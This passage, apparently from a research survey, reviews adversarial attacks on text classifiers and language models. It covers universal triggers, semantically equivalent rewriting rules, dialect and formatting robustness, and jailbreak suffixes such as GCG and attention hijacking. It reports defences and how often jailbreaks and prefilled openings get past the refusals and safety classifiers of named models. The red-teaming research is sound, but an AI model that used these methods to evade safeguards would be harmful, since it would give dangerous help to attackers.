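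A fluency penalty can also change a trigger's content in the attacker's favour. In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022) searched for phrases that make a chatbot produce toxic replies. Adding a language-model term cut the triggers' average perplexity from about 10 million to 10,000, but it also made the triggers more toxic, and they provoked more toxic replies according to two of three automatic classifiers. This task has no correct label to preserve, but as with film reviews, the reason may be that the most effective meaningful phrases are often those that express what the attacker wants.

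Arockiaraj and colleagues also repeatedly found new triggers against a classifier, put them in front of the training reviews, and retrained the classifier on these reviews with their original labels. Accuracy under attack rose from 0.12 to 0.48 according to the abstract, but from 0.03 to 0.49 according to the detailed results. The retrained model still misclassified about half of the attacked reviews. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews rose slightly, from 82.5% to 83.9%.

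The best version was trained only on reviews with triggers in front. It may have learned to give less weight to the first three words, which would help against this attack but not against a trigger elsewhere in the text. The paper doesn't report testing this.

### Filters for improbable text

Unnatural triggers are vulnerable to a simple defence. In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested a filter that deletes a word whenever doing so lowers the text's perplexity. Their triggers were phrases such as "Videos Loading Replay", which they traced to scraps of web pages in the language model's training data. On film reviews, the filter cut the success rate of one set of five-word triggers from 62.6% to 14.4%. It also deleted useful words, which lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by 2.5 points.

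This filter would probably work less well on a phrase like "the accident forced the empty windows shut down". Deleting "accident" makes the text less probable, since it leaves "the forced the empty windows", so the filter would keep the word. Filters based on average word frequency or GPT-2 loss have a similar problem. In NLI, Song and colleagues' triggers had a lower average GPT-2 loss than the original hypotheses, so a filter strict enough to reject them would also reject many ordinary sentences.

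A trigger may not need to be fluent to escape notice in a long text. In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, Le, Park and Lee (2020) added three-token triggers from the original search to the end of news articles and asked 78 people to rate the articles' readability from 1 to 10. The average fell from 7.4 to 7.0 for 500-word articles and rose from 7.5 to 7.8 for 50-word ones. The triggers therefore did little harm to readability, but the participants weren't looking for an attack, and careful readers might still notice them.

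Le and colleagues designed a defence, DARCY, that doesn't depend on how the trigger reads. The defender teaches the classifier a few false associations, called trapdoors. For example, the defender puts "queen gambit" in front of some negative reviews and labels them positive during training. An attacker who searches for a trigger that makes the classifier label negative reviews positive is then likely to find this phrase or one with a similar effect. A second network, trained to recognise the trapdoors' effect on the classifier's last layer, flags text that contains such a trigger.

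With five trapdoors per label, DARCY caught 85% to 100% of attacked texts, even when the attacker skipped the search's 20 best candidates at each step. Detection fell sharply when the attacker had access to the second network. Le and colleagues tested only triggers from the word-by-word search. A search limited to a generator's fluent phrases might never come near a trapdoor such as "queen gambit".

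Fluent attacks can still leave statistical traces. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, studied text added to the end of harmful requests to make language models comply. They chose 1,012 ordinary prompts to match the perplexity of the more fluent attacks, so perplexity over the whole prompt could not tell the two apart better than chance. Looking for the least probable stretch within each prompt worked much better.

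Their own detector follows the model's entropy, its uncertainty about the next token, through the prompt. If Zₜ is the entropy at token t compared with its usual level in the system's fixed instructions, the detector keeps a running total,

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ),

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. A single surprising word has little lasting effect, but a long run of slightly raised values adds up. For standardised values of 0.5, −1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the total goes from 0.5 to 0, then to 0.8, 1.5 and 2.4. On one seven-billion-parameter model, this detector reached an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best method based on stretches of text.

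Replacing entropy with the improbability of each token raised the score further, to 0.87. Improbable wording therefore still helps detect fluent attacks if the detector adds up the improbability along the text instead of averaging it over the whole prompt. But the published figures imply that the entropy version also flags about one in five ordinary prompts, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues warn that attackers could design text that keeps the entropy low.

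## Rewriting rules that apply to many inputs

A trigger adds the same words to every text. A rewriting rule replaces words already in the text, such as "What color" with "Which color", and has no effect on texts that don't contain them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, found such rules by attacking single sentences and then generalising the edits that worked.

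### From one paraphrase to a rule

The attack on a single sentence needs only black-box access. Ribeiro and colleagues translate the sentence into Portuguese and French and back into English to produce a list of paraphrases. They submit these to the model until its answer changes. A paraphrase that changes the answer but keeps the meaning is called a semantically equivalent adversary.

The translation models also give each paraphrase x′ of a sentence x a probability, P(x′ | x). This number isn't comparable between sentences, because a sentence with many good paraphrases has to divide the probability among them. The similarity score therefore compares the paraphrase with the original sentence's own probability of coming back unchanged:

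S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x)).

In an invented example, sentence A has a probability of 0.10 of coming back unchanged and 0.08 of coming back as a particular paraphrase, so the paraphrase scores 0.08/0.10 = 0.8. For sentence B, these probabilities are 0.50 and 0.10, so its paraphrase scores only 0.2, even though that paraphrase has a higher raw probability than A's.

Ribeiro and colleagues count two sentences as equivalent if S is at least 0.0008, a threshold they set using crowdworkers' judgements. A paraphrase can thus be 1,250 times less probable than the original sentence and still pass.

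One of their targets was a visual question answering model, which answers questions about a picture. Asked "What color is the tray?", it correctly answered pink, but "Which color is the tray?" made it answer green. Several rules could describe this edit:

- "What" → "Which"
- "What color" → "Which color"
- "What NOUN" → "Which NOUN", where NOUN stands for any noun

The first rule applies to the most questions, but it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?". The second is safe but works only on questions about color. The third also covers questions like "What kind of floor is it?" and leaves "What is he doing?" unchanged, because no noun follows "What".

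A filter makes this choice automatically by keeping a rule only if at least 90% of the sentences it changes stay equivalent to the originals, according to the similarity score. The rule "What" → "Which" fails this test, while "What NOUN" → "Which NOUN" passes.

### Choosing a set of rules

The search produces more rules than a person would want to read, and many of them fool the model on the same sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore look for a set R of at most B rules that maximises

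Σ over x of [ max over r in R of S(x, r(x)) × SEA(x, r(x)) ],

where SEA is 1 if the rewritten sentence r(x) is a semantically equivalent adversary and 0 otherwise. Each sentence counts once, with its best rule, so a rule that only repeats what another rule achieves adds nothing. This is the idea of keeping two changes in the earlier four-input example, extended to B rules.

Finding the best set of rules is NP-hard, so the rules are chosen with a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the rule that raises the total score most. Suppose that rule A fools the model on questions 1 to 3, rule B on questions 4 to 6 and rule C on questions 2 to 5, that every score is 1, and that the tester can keep two rules. The greedy method takes C first because it covers four questions. Adding A or B then covers only one more question, for a total of five, whereas A and B together would have covered all six.

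The greedy total is always at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. This holds because the objective is submodular, meaning that a rule never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. But the guarantee applies only to the total computed from the similarity score. If that score wrongly accepts a rule, the greedy method may pick that rule because it changes so many answers.

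### How many inputs the rules reach

A single rule changed few answers. Each of the four rules that Ribeiro and colleagues list for visual questions made between 2.1% and 3.9% of the model's correct answers wrong, and together the rules made more than 10% wrong. For film reviews, replacing "movie" with "film" changed 2% of the correct predictions, and replacing "is" with "was" changed 4%. Adding a second question mark changed 3% of a reading comprehension system's correct answers.

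The next table compares these rules with single-input paraphrases. The figures are shares of inputs that the model had originally answered correctly.

| Change | Visual questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Most damaging single rule listed | 3.9% | 4% |
| Up to ten rules accepted by an expert (average) | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Highest-scoring paraphrase for each input | 36% | 26% |
| Paraphrase that people chose from the top five | 45% | 33% |

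The paraphrase figures come from 100 inputs per task and count only cases where the median rating for similarity of meaning, from at least ten raters, was 4 or more out of 5. Experts judged each rule as a whole, so some of the changed answers may come from sentences the rule didn't suit. The gap in valid successes could therefore be larger than the table shows.

Part of the gap comes from edits that can't become rules. When crowdworkers wrote their own paraphrases, one changed "How many suitcases?" to "How many suitcases are sitting on the shelf?", which is a fair paraphrase only if the picture shows suitcases on a shelf. The crowdworkers fooled the models about as often as the automatic paraphrases did, but often on different inputs.

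A rule also does nothing where its pattern is missing. Its coverage is

share of inputs that contain the pattern × share of those on which the model is fooled.

Nie (2019), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models (ACL 2018)*, a blog post about the paper, points out that the published figures don't separate how often a rule applies from how often it works when it does. Replacing "color" with "colour" changed 2.2% of the answers. If only 2.2% of the questions contain "color", the rule worked every time it applied. A rule that applied to every question and changed the same share of answers would reveal a much milder weakness.

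### Expert review and repair

Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or language processing to write up to ten rules for each task. The participants' rules changed only 3.0% of the correct answers to visual questions and 3.3% of the correct predictions for film reviews. They spent less time judging 20 automatically found rules than writing their own (10.1 minutes instead of 16.9 for visual questions), and the resulting sets of rules were much more damaging.

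On average, these experts accepted 17.32 of the 20 rules for film reviews but only 8.69 of the 20 for visual questions. They therefore rejected more than half of the visual question rules, although those rules had passed the 90% filter. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in", which turned "What is on?" into "What is in?". Another deleted "on" after a verb and produced "What are the planes parked?".

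The difference between the tasks probably reflects how much rewording each one allows before the correct label changes. At least 20 of the 26 experts accepted the rule that replaces "is" with "was" in film reviews. A review gets the same label whether it says the film "is" terrible or "was" terrible, but when applied to fact-checking, the same rule would make the false claim "Angela Merkel is the chancellor of Germany" true.

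Rules also make a model easier to repair. Ribeiro and colleagues took the rules that at least 20 experts had accepted, 4 for visual questions and 16 for film reviews, and applied them to the training data. They retrained both models on the original and rewritten examples, then applied the same rules to validation examples that each model had answered correctly.

| Task | Errors on rewritten inputs, before | After | Errors on ordinary inputs, before | After |
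|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual questions | 12.6% | 1.4% | 44.4% | 45.7% |
| Film reviews | 12.6% | 3.4% | 22.1% | 21.3% |

The changes on ordinary inputs were not statistically significant. Retraining with these rules is safer than retraining with a trigger like "nobody", because people had checked that the rules keep the meaning. Retraining also fixed an obvious gap, since the visual training data had no questions beginning with "Which". But the test used the same rules as training, so it doesn't show whether the models became more robust to other rewordings.

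### Rules for fact checking

In fact checking, hand-written rules were better than those the automatic method found. Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, wrote 65 rules for common sentence patterns in FEVER claims, of which 23 keep the claim's meaning and 42 negate it. One rule turns "X is a Y" into "There exists a Y called X". The negating rules swap the labels SUPPORTS and REFUTES, so the tester can work out the new label without asking anyone.

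This relabelling isn't always safe. One template turns "X was born in Y" into "X was never born". If the evidence refutes the original claim because X was born somewhere else, the new claim is false too, so changing its label to SUPPORTS would be a mistake.

The 65 rules matched 2,708 of 9,999 claims, or 27%, and produced 29,495 new ones. On the matched claims, the meaning-preserving rules lowered the accuracy of the four best systems from the first FEVER contest by 15 to 28 percentage points. Since the rules don't change the other 73% of claims, even the largest drop would be less than 8 points over the whole collection.

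Some of this damage occurred in the search for evidence. One system, Papelo, found 68.7% of the relevant evidence for the original claims but only 48.5% for the rewritten ones. When Thorne and Vlachos gave two simpler models the correct evidence, the meaning-preserving rules still lowered the models' scores by 12 and 16 points, so the rules also affected the verdict.

Thorne and colleagues later compared 61 handwritten rules with rules generated automatically by Ribeiro and colleagues' method. They obtained the automatic rules in three ways: by attacking a fact checker on all 9,999 development claims, by attacking it on a sample of 1,000, and by reusing rules made for film reviews.

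| Rules | Average error rate | Correct claims | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 63.16% | 89.5% | 56.53% |
| Automatic, all claims | 57.84% | 62.5% | 36.15% |
| Automatic, 1,000 claims | 53.90% | 55.0% | 29.65% |
| Automatic, from film reviews | 47.36% | 50.0% | 23.68% |

All three automatic sets had lower potency than unaltered claims (43.46%). Their rules often replaced "a" with "the" or deleted "only", and either change can make a different label correct. Rules taken from film reviews did this more often, although some, such as "movie" → "film", transferred well. The shares of correct claims come from samples of about 100, so the differences between the automatic sets are uncertain. The gap between them and the handwritten rules is too large to be due to chance.

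The automatic search was also slow. The number of queries grows with the square of the number of claims, so the search took about a day on the sample but more than two months on all the claims. Handwritten rules need no queries to the model, but they can go wrong when a sentence fits the pattern by accident. For example, one rule changed "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" to "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer".

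### Testing language models without labels

Software engineers use a similar approach called metamorphic testing. A tester who doesn't know the right output for an input may still know how changing the input should affect the output. For example, a program that squares numbers must give the same result for 7 and −7. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, argues that metamorphic testing suits language models because testers can use one such relation to check millions of inputs without anyone labelling them.

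Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier work and tried 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. Most require the answer to stay the same after an edit such as adding spaces, capitalising the text or replacing words with synonyms, while others require the answer to change. They used four tasks, including NLI and sentiment analysis, with 1,000 examples from each task's data set.

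The models violated the relations in 18% of about 561,000 tests, with rates for single relations ranging from 0% to 80%. The researchers inspected more than 900 violations and judged only 62% to be real mistakes. False alarms most often came from rewrites that changed the text too much or too little. For example, a misspelling rule turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Multiplying 18% by 62% suggests real mistakes in about 11% of tests, but this estimate is rough because the inspected sample gave rare and common violations equal weight.

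Repeating a test doesn't reliably expose these false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran the failed tests nine more times. Violations caused by a faulty rewrite recurred in all ten runs 46% of the time, compared with 21% for real mistakes. This is probably because a model gives the new answer consistently when that answer is correct for the rewritten text.

Some of these relations are not fixed rules like "movie" → "film". For "paraphrase the text", Cho and colleagues had a language model write a new sentence each time, which is closer to a single-input attack.

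### Grammar rules and formatting

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) applied grammar rules from several English dialects to multiple-choice questions and tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, they report how many questions each rule applies to, the figure that Nie had found missing. These dialects are normal ways of speaking, so a model that fails on them works less well for some users than for others, even if nobody is attacking it.

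The last column of the table spreads each loss over all 32,667 questions.

| Rule | Questions reached | Accuracy loss on those | Loss over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is it a difference" for "is there a difference" | 1,629 | 3.11 points | 0.16 points |
| "y'all" for "you" | 1,377 | 1.26 points | 0.05 points |
| Move a phrase to the front | 14,760 | 1.77 points | 0.80 points |
| Leave out prepositions | 28,036 | 1.22 points | 1.05 points |

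The first rule does the most damage per question it applies to, but leaving out prepositions does more damage overall because it applies to 17 times as many questions. Leaving out prepositions is also more likely to change a question's meaning. Pan and colleagues rely on an earlier check of the rewriting software by dialect speakers, but the dialects they name for that check don't include Singaporean English, the source of the preposition rule.

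Automatic checks can miss this problem too. *Trans-EnV* (2025), another system for rewriting questions in varieties of English, has a language model check whether the meaning survived but tells it to ignore missing or incorrect prepositions, so it would probably accept the change from "What is on?" to "What is in?". *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), which uses *Trans-EnV*'s rules to imitate learners of English, adds human ratings of 360 rewritten questions.

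These accuracy losses look smaller than Ribeiro and colleagues' figures partly because they are net losses. When Pan and colleagues applied all the rules for Singaporean English to MMLU, a broad exam-style test, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by only 2.8 points, even though it missed 11.2% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. The rewriting must also have turned many wrong answers into right ones, and some changes in both directions may just be different guesses.

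*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with changes to spelling and formatting. Each change had to leave the expected answer the same and remove no information needed to reach it, which is close to label preservation. A language model checked samples of every type of change, and three experts also checked the riskiest types, such as typos and deleted function words. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases.

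The table gives the average drop in accuracy for each type of change, in percentage points. Each average covers six multiple-choice tests and uses the most damaging change of that type for each test.

| Model | Typos, spacing and similar | Characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
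| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Putting quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around a prompt comes closest to a universal change that can't alter the correct answer, because it fits any question and leaves the wording alone. It lowered the smallest Llama model's score by more than 20 points, but the two commercial models' scores by less than 2.

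The paraphrases did little harm to most models, even though each question had its own paraphrase. GPT-4o wrote them without trying to fool the model under test, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues kept trying paraphrases until one fooled the model. Changing each input separately does much more damage when the attacker searches for a change that works.

Combining rules can do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. On 4,452 questions to which three Singaporean English rules all applied, Pan and colleagues measured a combined loss of 2.00 points, while the separate losses added up to 1.21. Romanou and colleagues tested pairs of changes on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, and some pairs cut its MMLU accuracy by up to about 45%. A tester who combines rules has to check the meaning of the combined result as well as that of each rule.

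## Universal and single-input attacks on large language models

A chatbot built on a large language model writes an answer instead of choosing a label, and its developers train it to refuse requests for harmful help. A jailbreak is an attack that gets the model to comply anyway. Many jailbreaks add a short string of text, called a suffix, to the end of the request. The attacker can search for a separate suffix for each request or use one suffix for all requests.

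### What counts as a valid success

A suffix leaves the words of the request in place but can still change the meaning of the whole message, much as "nobody" can change the meaning of a hypothesis in NLI. A model should refuse a harmful request, but if the suffix makes the request harmless, the model is right to answer it.

*AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to teach people how to bully others online. The suffix turned the message towards recognising abusive language, and the model explained how to identify and prevent bullying. An automatic check that only looked for typical refusal phrases counted this as a successful attack. The same check counted an attack as failed when a model apologised and then gave harmful help. When GPT-4 scored the answers instead, success rates fell by 10–15%.

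An attack therefore counts as a success only if the model gives real help with the original request, whether or not a reader would notice the suffix. GCG, a gradient-based search that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, usually produces gibberish suffixes. In one of Paulus and colleagues' tests, these had a perplexity of about 91,000, which a perplexity filter would easily catch. Suffixes from a language model trained to write them had a perplexity of 12.

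### Suffixes made for one request can work on many

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2, a small Google model. They optimised each suffix for a single harmful request, then tested it on 741 requests, for nearly 900,000 prompts in all. They defined a suffix's universality as its success rate over all 741 requests. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave, and they counted scores of at least 0.65 as successes.

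Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, or about 15, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%, even though the search had rewarded success on only one request. An attack made for one input can therefore be universal, so a tester can't judge how widely a change works by how the attacker found it.

The 1,200 suffixes are not independent, because they came from only 300 searches and include versions from intermediate steps. Universality also depends on the model. In a smaller test with ten requests and three runs for each model, suffixes made for one request worked on an average of 11.2% of other requests for Gemma 2, 2.1% for Llama 3.1 and 35.1% for Qwen 2.5.

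### Why some suffixes are universal

Chat software puts a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where the model's answer begins. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes work mainly through these tokens. When they blocked attention (the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier ones) between the suffix and the marker tokens in 1,000 successful attacks, nearly all of the attacks failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text only occasionally stopped the attack.

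They also tested the reverse by copying the attention output at the marker tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

To measure how strongly a suffix affects the marker tokens, let y be the attention output at the last of them in one layer of the network, and let c be the part of y that comes from a given group of tokens. The group's dominance is

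dominance = (c · y) / (y · y),

and the values for all groups add up to 1. In an invented example, y is (4, 2), of which the suffix contributes (3, 2), the request (0.5, 0) and all other tokens (0.5, 0). The suffix has a dominance of 16/20 = 0.8, and the request has only 0.1.

In some layers of Gemma 2, the suffix accounted for almost all of the attention output and the request for almost none. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. GCG suffixes dominated the attention output over 1.5 times as strongly as other added texts, including handwritten jailbreaks.

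The more universal suffixes also tended to have higher dominance, with a correlation of 0.55 in one layer of Gemma 2 and 0.62 in one layer of Qwen 2.5. Ben-Tov and colleagues found the same relationship among attacks that the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of success. This is probably because a suffix that outweighs the request at this point has much the same effect whatever the request is, though the model can still draw on the request when it writes the rest of its answer. Correlations of this size leave much of the variation between suffixes unexplained.

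These results suggested a defence that works without detecting whether a message contains a suffix. It finds the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to the marker tokens and reduces them to a tenth of their size. On prompts chosen so that 60% succeeded without the defence, the success rate fell to 9.3% for Gemma 2, 16.3% for Qwen 2.5 and 23.7% for Llama 3.1. Scores on MMLU fell by at most one point, and scores on a test of helpfulness by at most 2.2. The suffixes came from searches against undefended models, so an attacker who designed one to overcome the defence might succeed more often.

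### One shared suffix or many separate ones

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models Using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of attack using the same search method. It used 50 harmful requests from each of four collections. The single-input attack optimised a separate suffix for each request, while the universal attack optimised one suffix for all 50 requests from a collection. An answer counted as harmful only if two automatic judges agreed that it was.

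| Model | Separate suffixes | One suffix per collection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 20.5% | 12.5% |
| Vicuna | 31.5% | 37.5% |
| Mistral | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| Falcon | 50.5% | 25.5% |
| MPT | 45.5% | 30.0% |

Shared suffixes did worse than separate ones on four of the five models, and on Falcon they succeeded only half as often, though Biswas and colleagues call the results comparable. The average success rates are 31.5% for shared suffixes and 41.6% for separate ones. On Vicuna, the exception, the separate searches must have missed suffixes that would have worked. Biswas and colleagues tested the shared suffixes on the same requests they had used in the search, which gave those suffixes an advantage, so the table doesn't show how well they would work on new requests.

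Ben-Tov and colleagues optimised one GCG suffix for ten requests together and ten suffixes for one request each, using the same total compute, and tested them on new requests. About a third of the single-request suffixes were more universal than the shared one on Qwen 2.5, 37.5% were on Llama 3.1, and none were on Gemma 2. Optimising over many requests at once can produce a universal suffix, but on some models an attacker can do better by making several single-request suffixes and keeping the best.

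In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) studied decision models, which choose among fixed answers instead of writing text. They found that, under a limited search budget, one shared addition flipped the model's answers on more unseen documents than searching separately for each document did.

### Generators that write a suffix for each request

An attacker can also train a language model to write the suffixes. Paulus and colleagues describe this as a third option between single-input and universal attacks. Let L(x, q) be a loss that is low when the target model starts to comply with request x followed by suffix q, and when q reads naturally. The three attackers then solve different problems:

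- Single-input: for each x, find the q that minimises L(x, q).
- Universal: find the one q that minimises the sum of L(x, q) over all x.
- Generator: train a model g to minimise the sum of L(x, g(x)) over all x.

The third problem becomes the second if g always writes the same suffix, and it would match the first if g could write the best possible suffix for every request. Like the GPT-2 models that wrote fact-checking claims, the generator is not strictly a universal attack, but most of the computation happens in advance. Training took about 16 hours for the smaller target models. The generator then wrote each suffix in one or two seconds, while a separate search took over 20 minutes.

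The next table compares the generator with GCG when the attacker has one attempt per request. The separate suffixes were tested on the requests they were made for, while the shared suffix and the generator were tested on new requests.

| Model | GCG, separate | GCG, shared | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 99.1% | 36.7% | 33.4% |
| Vicuna 13B | 95.4% | 29.4% | 19.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
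| Mistral 7B | 100% | 46.2% | 54.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 100% | 58.5% | 78.8% |
| Pythia 12B | 100% | 96.8% | 80.3% |

The generator, which adapts the suffix to each request, did better than a fixed suffix on two models, worse on three and the same on one. Its main advantages were natural wording and speed, which lets an attacker try several suffixes. With ten attempts per request, its success rate on Vicuna 7B rose to 87.5%. These figures come from checking for refusal phrases, so some of the successes are not valid.

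A newer generator produces suffixes without using the request as input. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained a small network on 1,686 of the GCG suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues had released, then randomly sampled new suffixes from it. They compared it with AmpleGCG-Plus, an earlier generator that takes the request as input. With 100 suffixes per request, the new generator succeeded on 96% of requests to a Llama 2 model and AmpleGCG-Plus on 99%. On GPT-4o, the new generator succeeded on 45% and AmpleGCG-Plus on at most 22%. The two generators were trained on different collections of suffixes, so the gap on GPT-4o may come from the training data rather than from leaving out the request.

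The 96% counts a request as a success if any of the 100 suffixes works, so it does not measure coverage. With a single suffix per request, the success rate was 5%. If each suffix had an independent 5% chance on every request, the attack would succeed on 72% of requests with 25 suffixes and 99.4% with 100. The measured rates were 73% and 96%, so the high success rate comes almost entirely from repeated attempts. Blocking users after a few suspicious messages would make this attack much weaker.

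### Whether the answers are still useful

Even when a model complies with the original request, its answer may be wrong or useless. Checking this is difficult for harmful requests, because few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon are correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, for which they knew the right answers. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and measured

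jailbreak tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before,

where "before" refers to the model without the added refusals, and "after" counts only the questions that the attacked model answered. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the tax is one third.

PAIR reduced accuracy the most, with the target losing up to 92% of its accuracy on school mathematics. In this attack, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. Rewriting can lose information from the question, but this doesn't explain the whole drop. TAP, a related attack, includes an instruction for the rewriting model to keep the core of the question, but the target still lost more than 40% of its accuracy on the hardest competition problems. Placing many example dialogues before the question reduced accuracy only slightly, although this attack got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology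 questions in one test.

Added text also did little damage in a larger study at Anthropic. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. GCG suffixes caused almost no accuracy loss on any of the models. Complex ciphers, which the model has to decode before it can answer, caused the largest losses.

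Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from greater capability across three sizes of Llama 3.1. The choice of attacks may explain the difference. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the Anthropic study used ciphers, which stronger models decode better, and none needed another language model to rewrite the request. Zhu and colleagues also reported the best result from ten ways of asking each question, since a determined attacker would try several.

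In these studies, attacks that leave the request unchanged often preserved its meaning better than those that rewrite each request individually. A chatbot can ignore a meaningless suffix and answer the request, whereas an NLI model has to judge a trigger as part of the hypothesis.

Rajput and Subramanyam's human ratings give limited support to the same conclusion. Four researchers rated answers to 20 requests, using only answers that an automatic judge had already marked as successful attacks. On a scale from 1 to 5, relevance to the request averaged 4.62 for the generator that doesn't use the request and 3.62 for AmpleGCG-Plus, which adapts to it. Some of the answers counted as successes for AmpleGCG-Plus had little to do with the request.

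### Current models

Many developers now screen messages and answers with classifiers separate from the model. In a May 2026 paper, Zhu and colleagues tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that puts a fixed text in front of the request, against Anthropic's classifiers. They drew the texts at random from 135 produced by a single search. On 25 harmful biology requests, between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past the classifier for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The attack reduced these models' accuracy on harmless questions by less than 5%.

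The same month, *Security Stress Test* (FAR.AI, 2026) reported success rates of 98% to 100% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A public jailbreak made for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged, so an attack can be universal across model versions as well as across requests.

Results for other models varied widely. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compared what it would cost an attacker to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but an attacker could get past those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

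The clearest recent case of wide coverage is an attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported in November that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When the researchers wrote the opening of its answer for it, using the same short text every time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.
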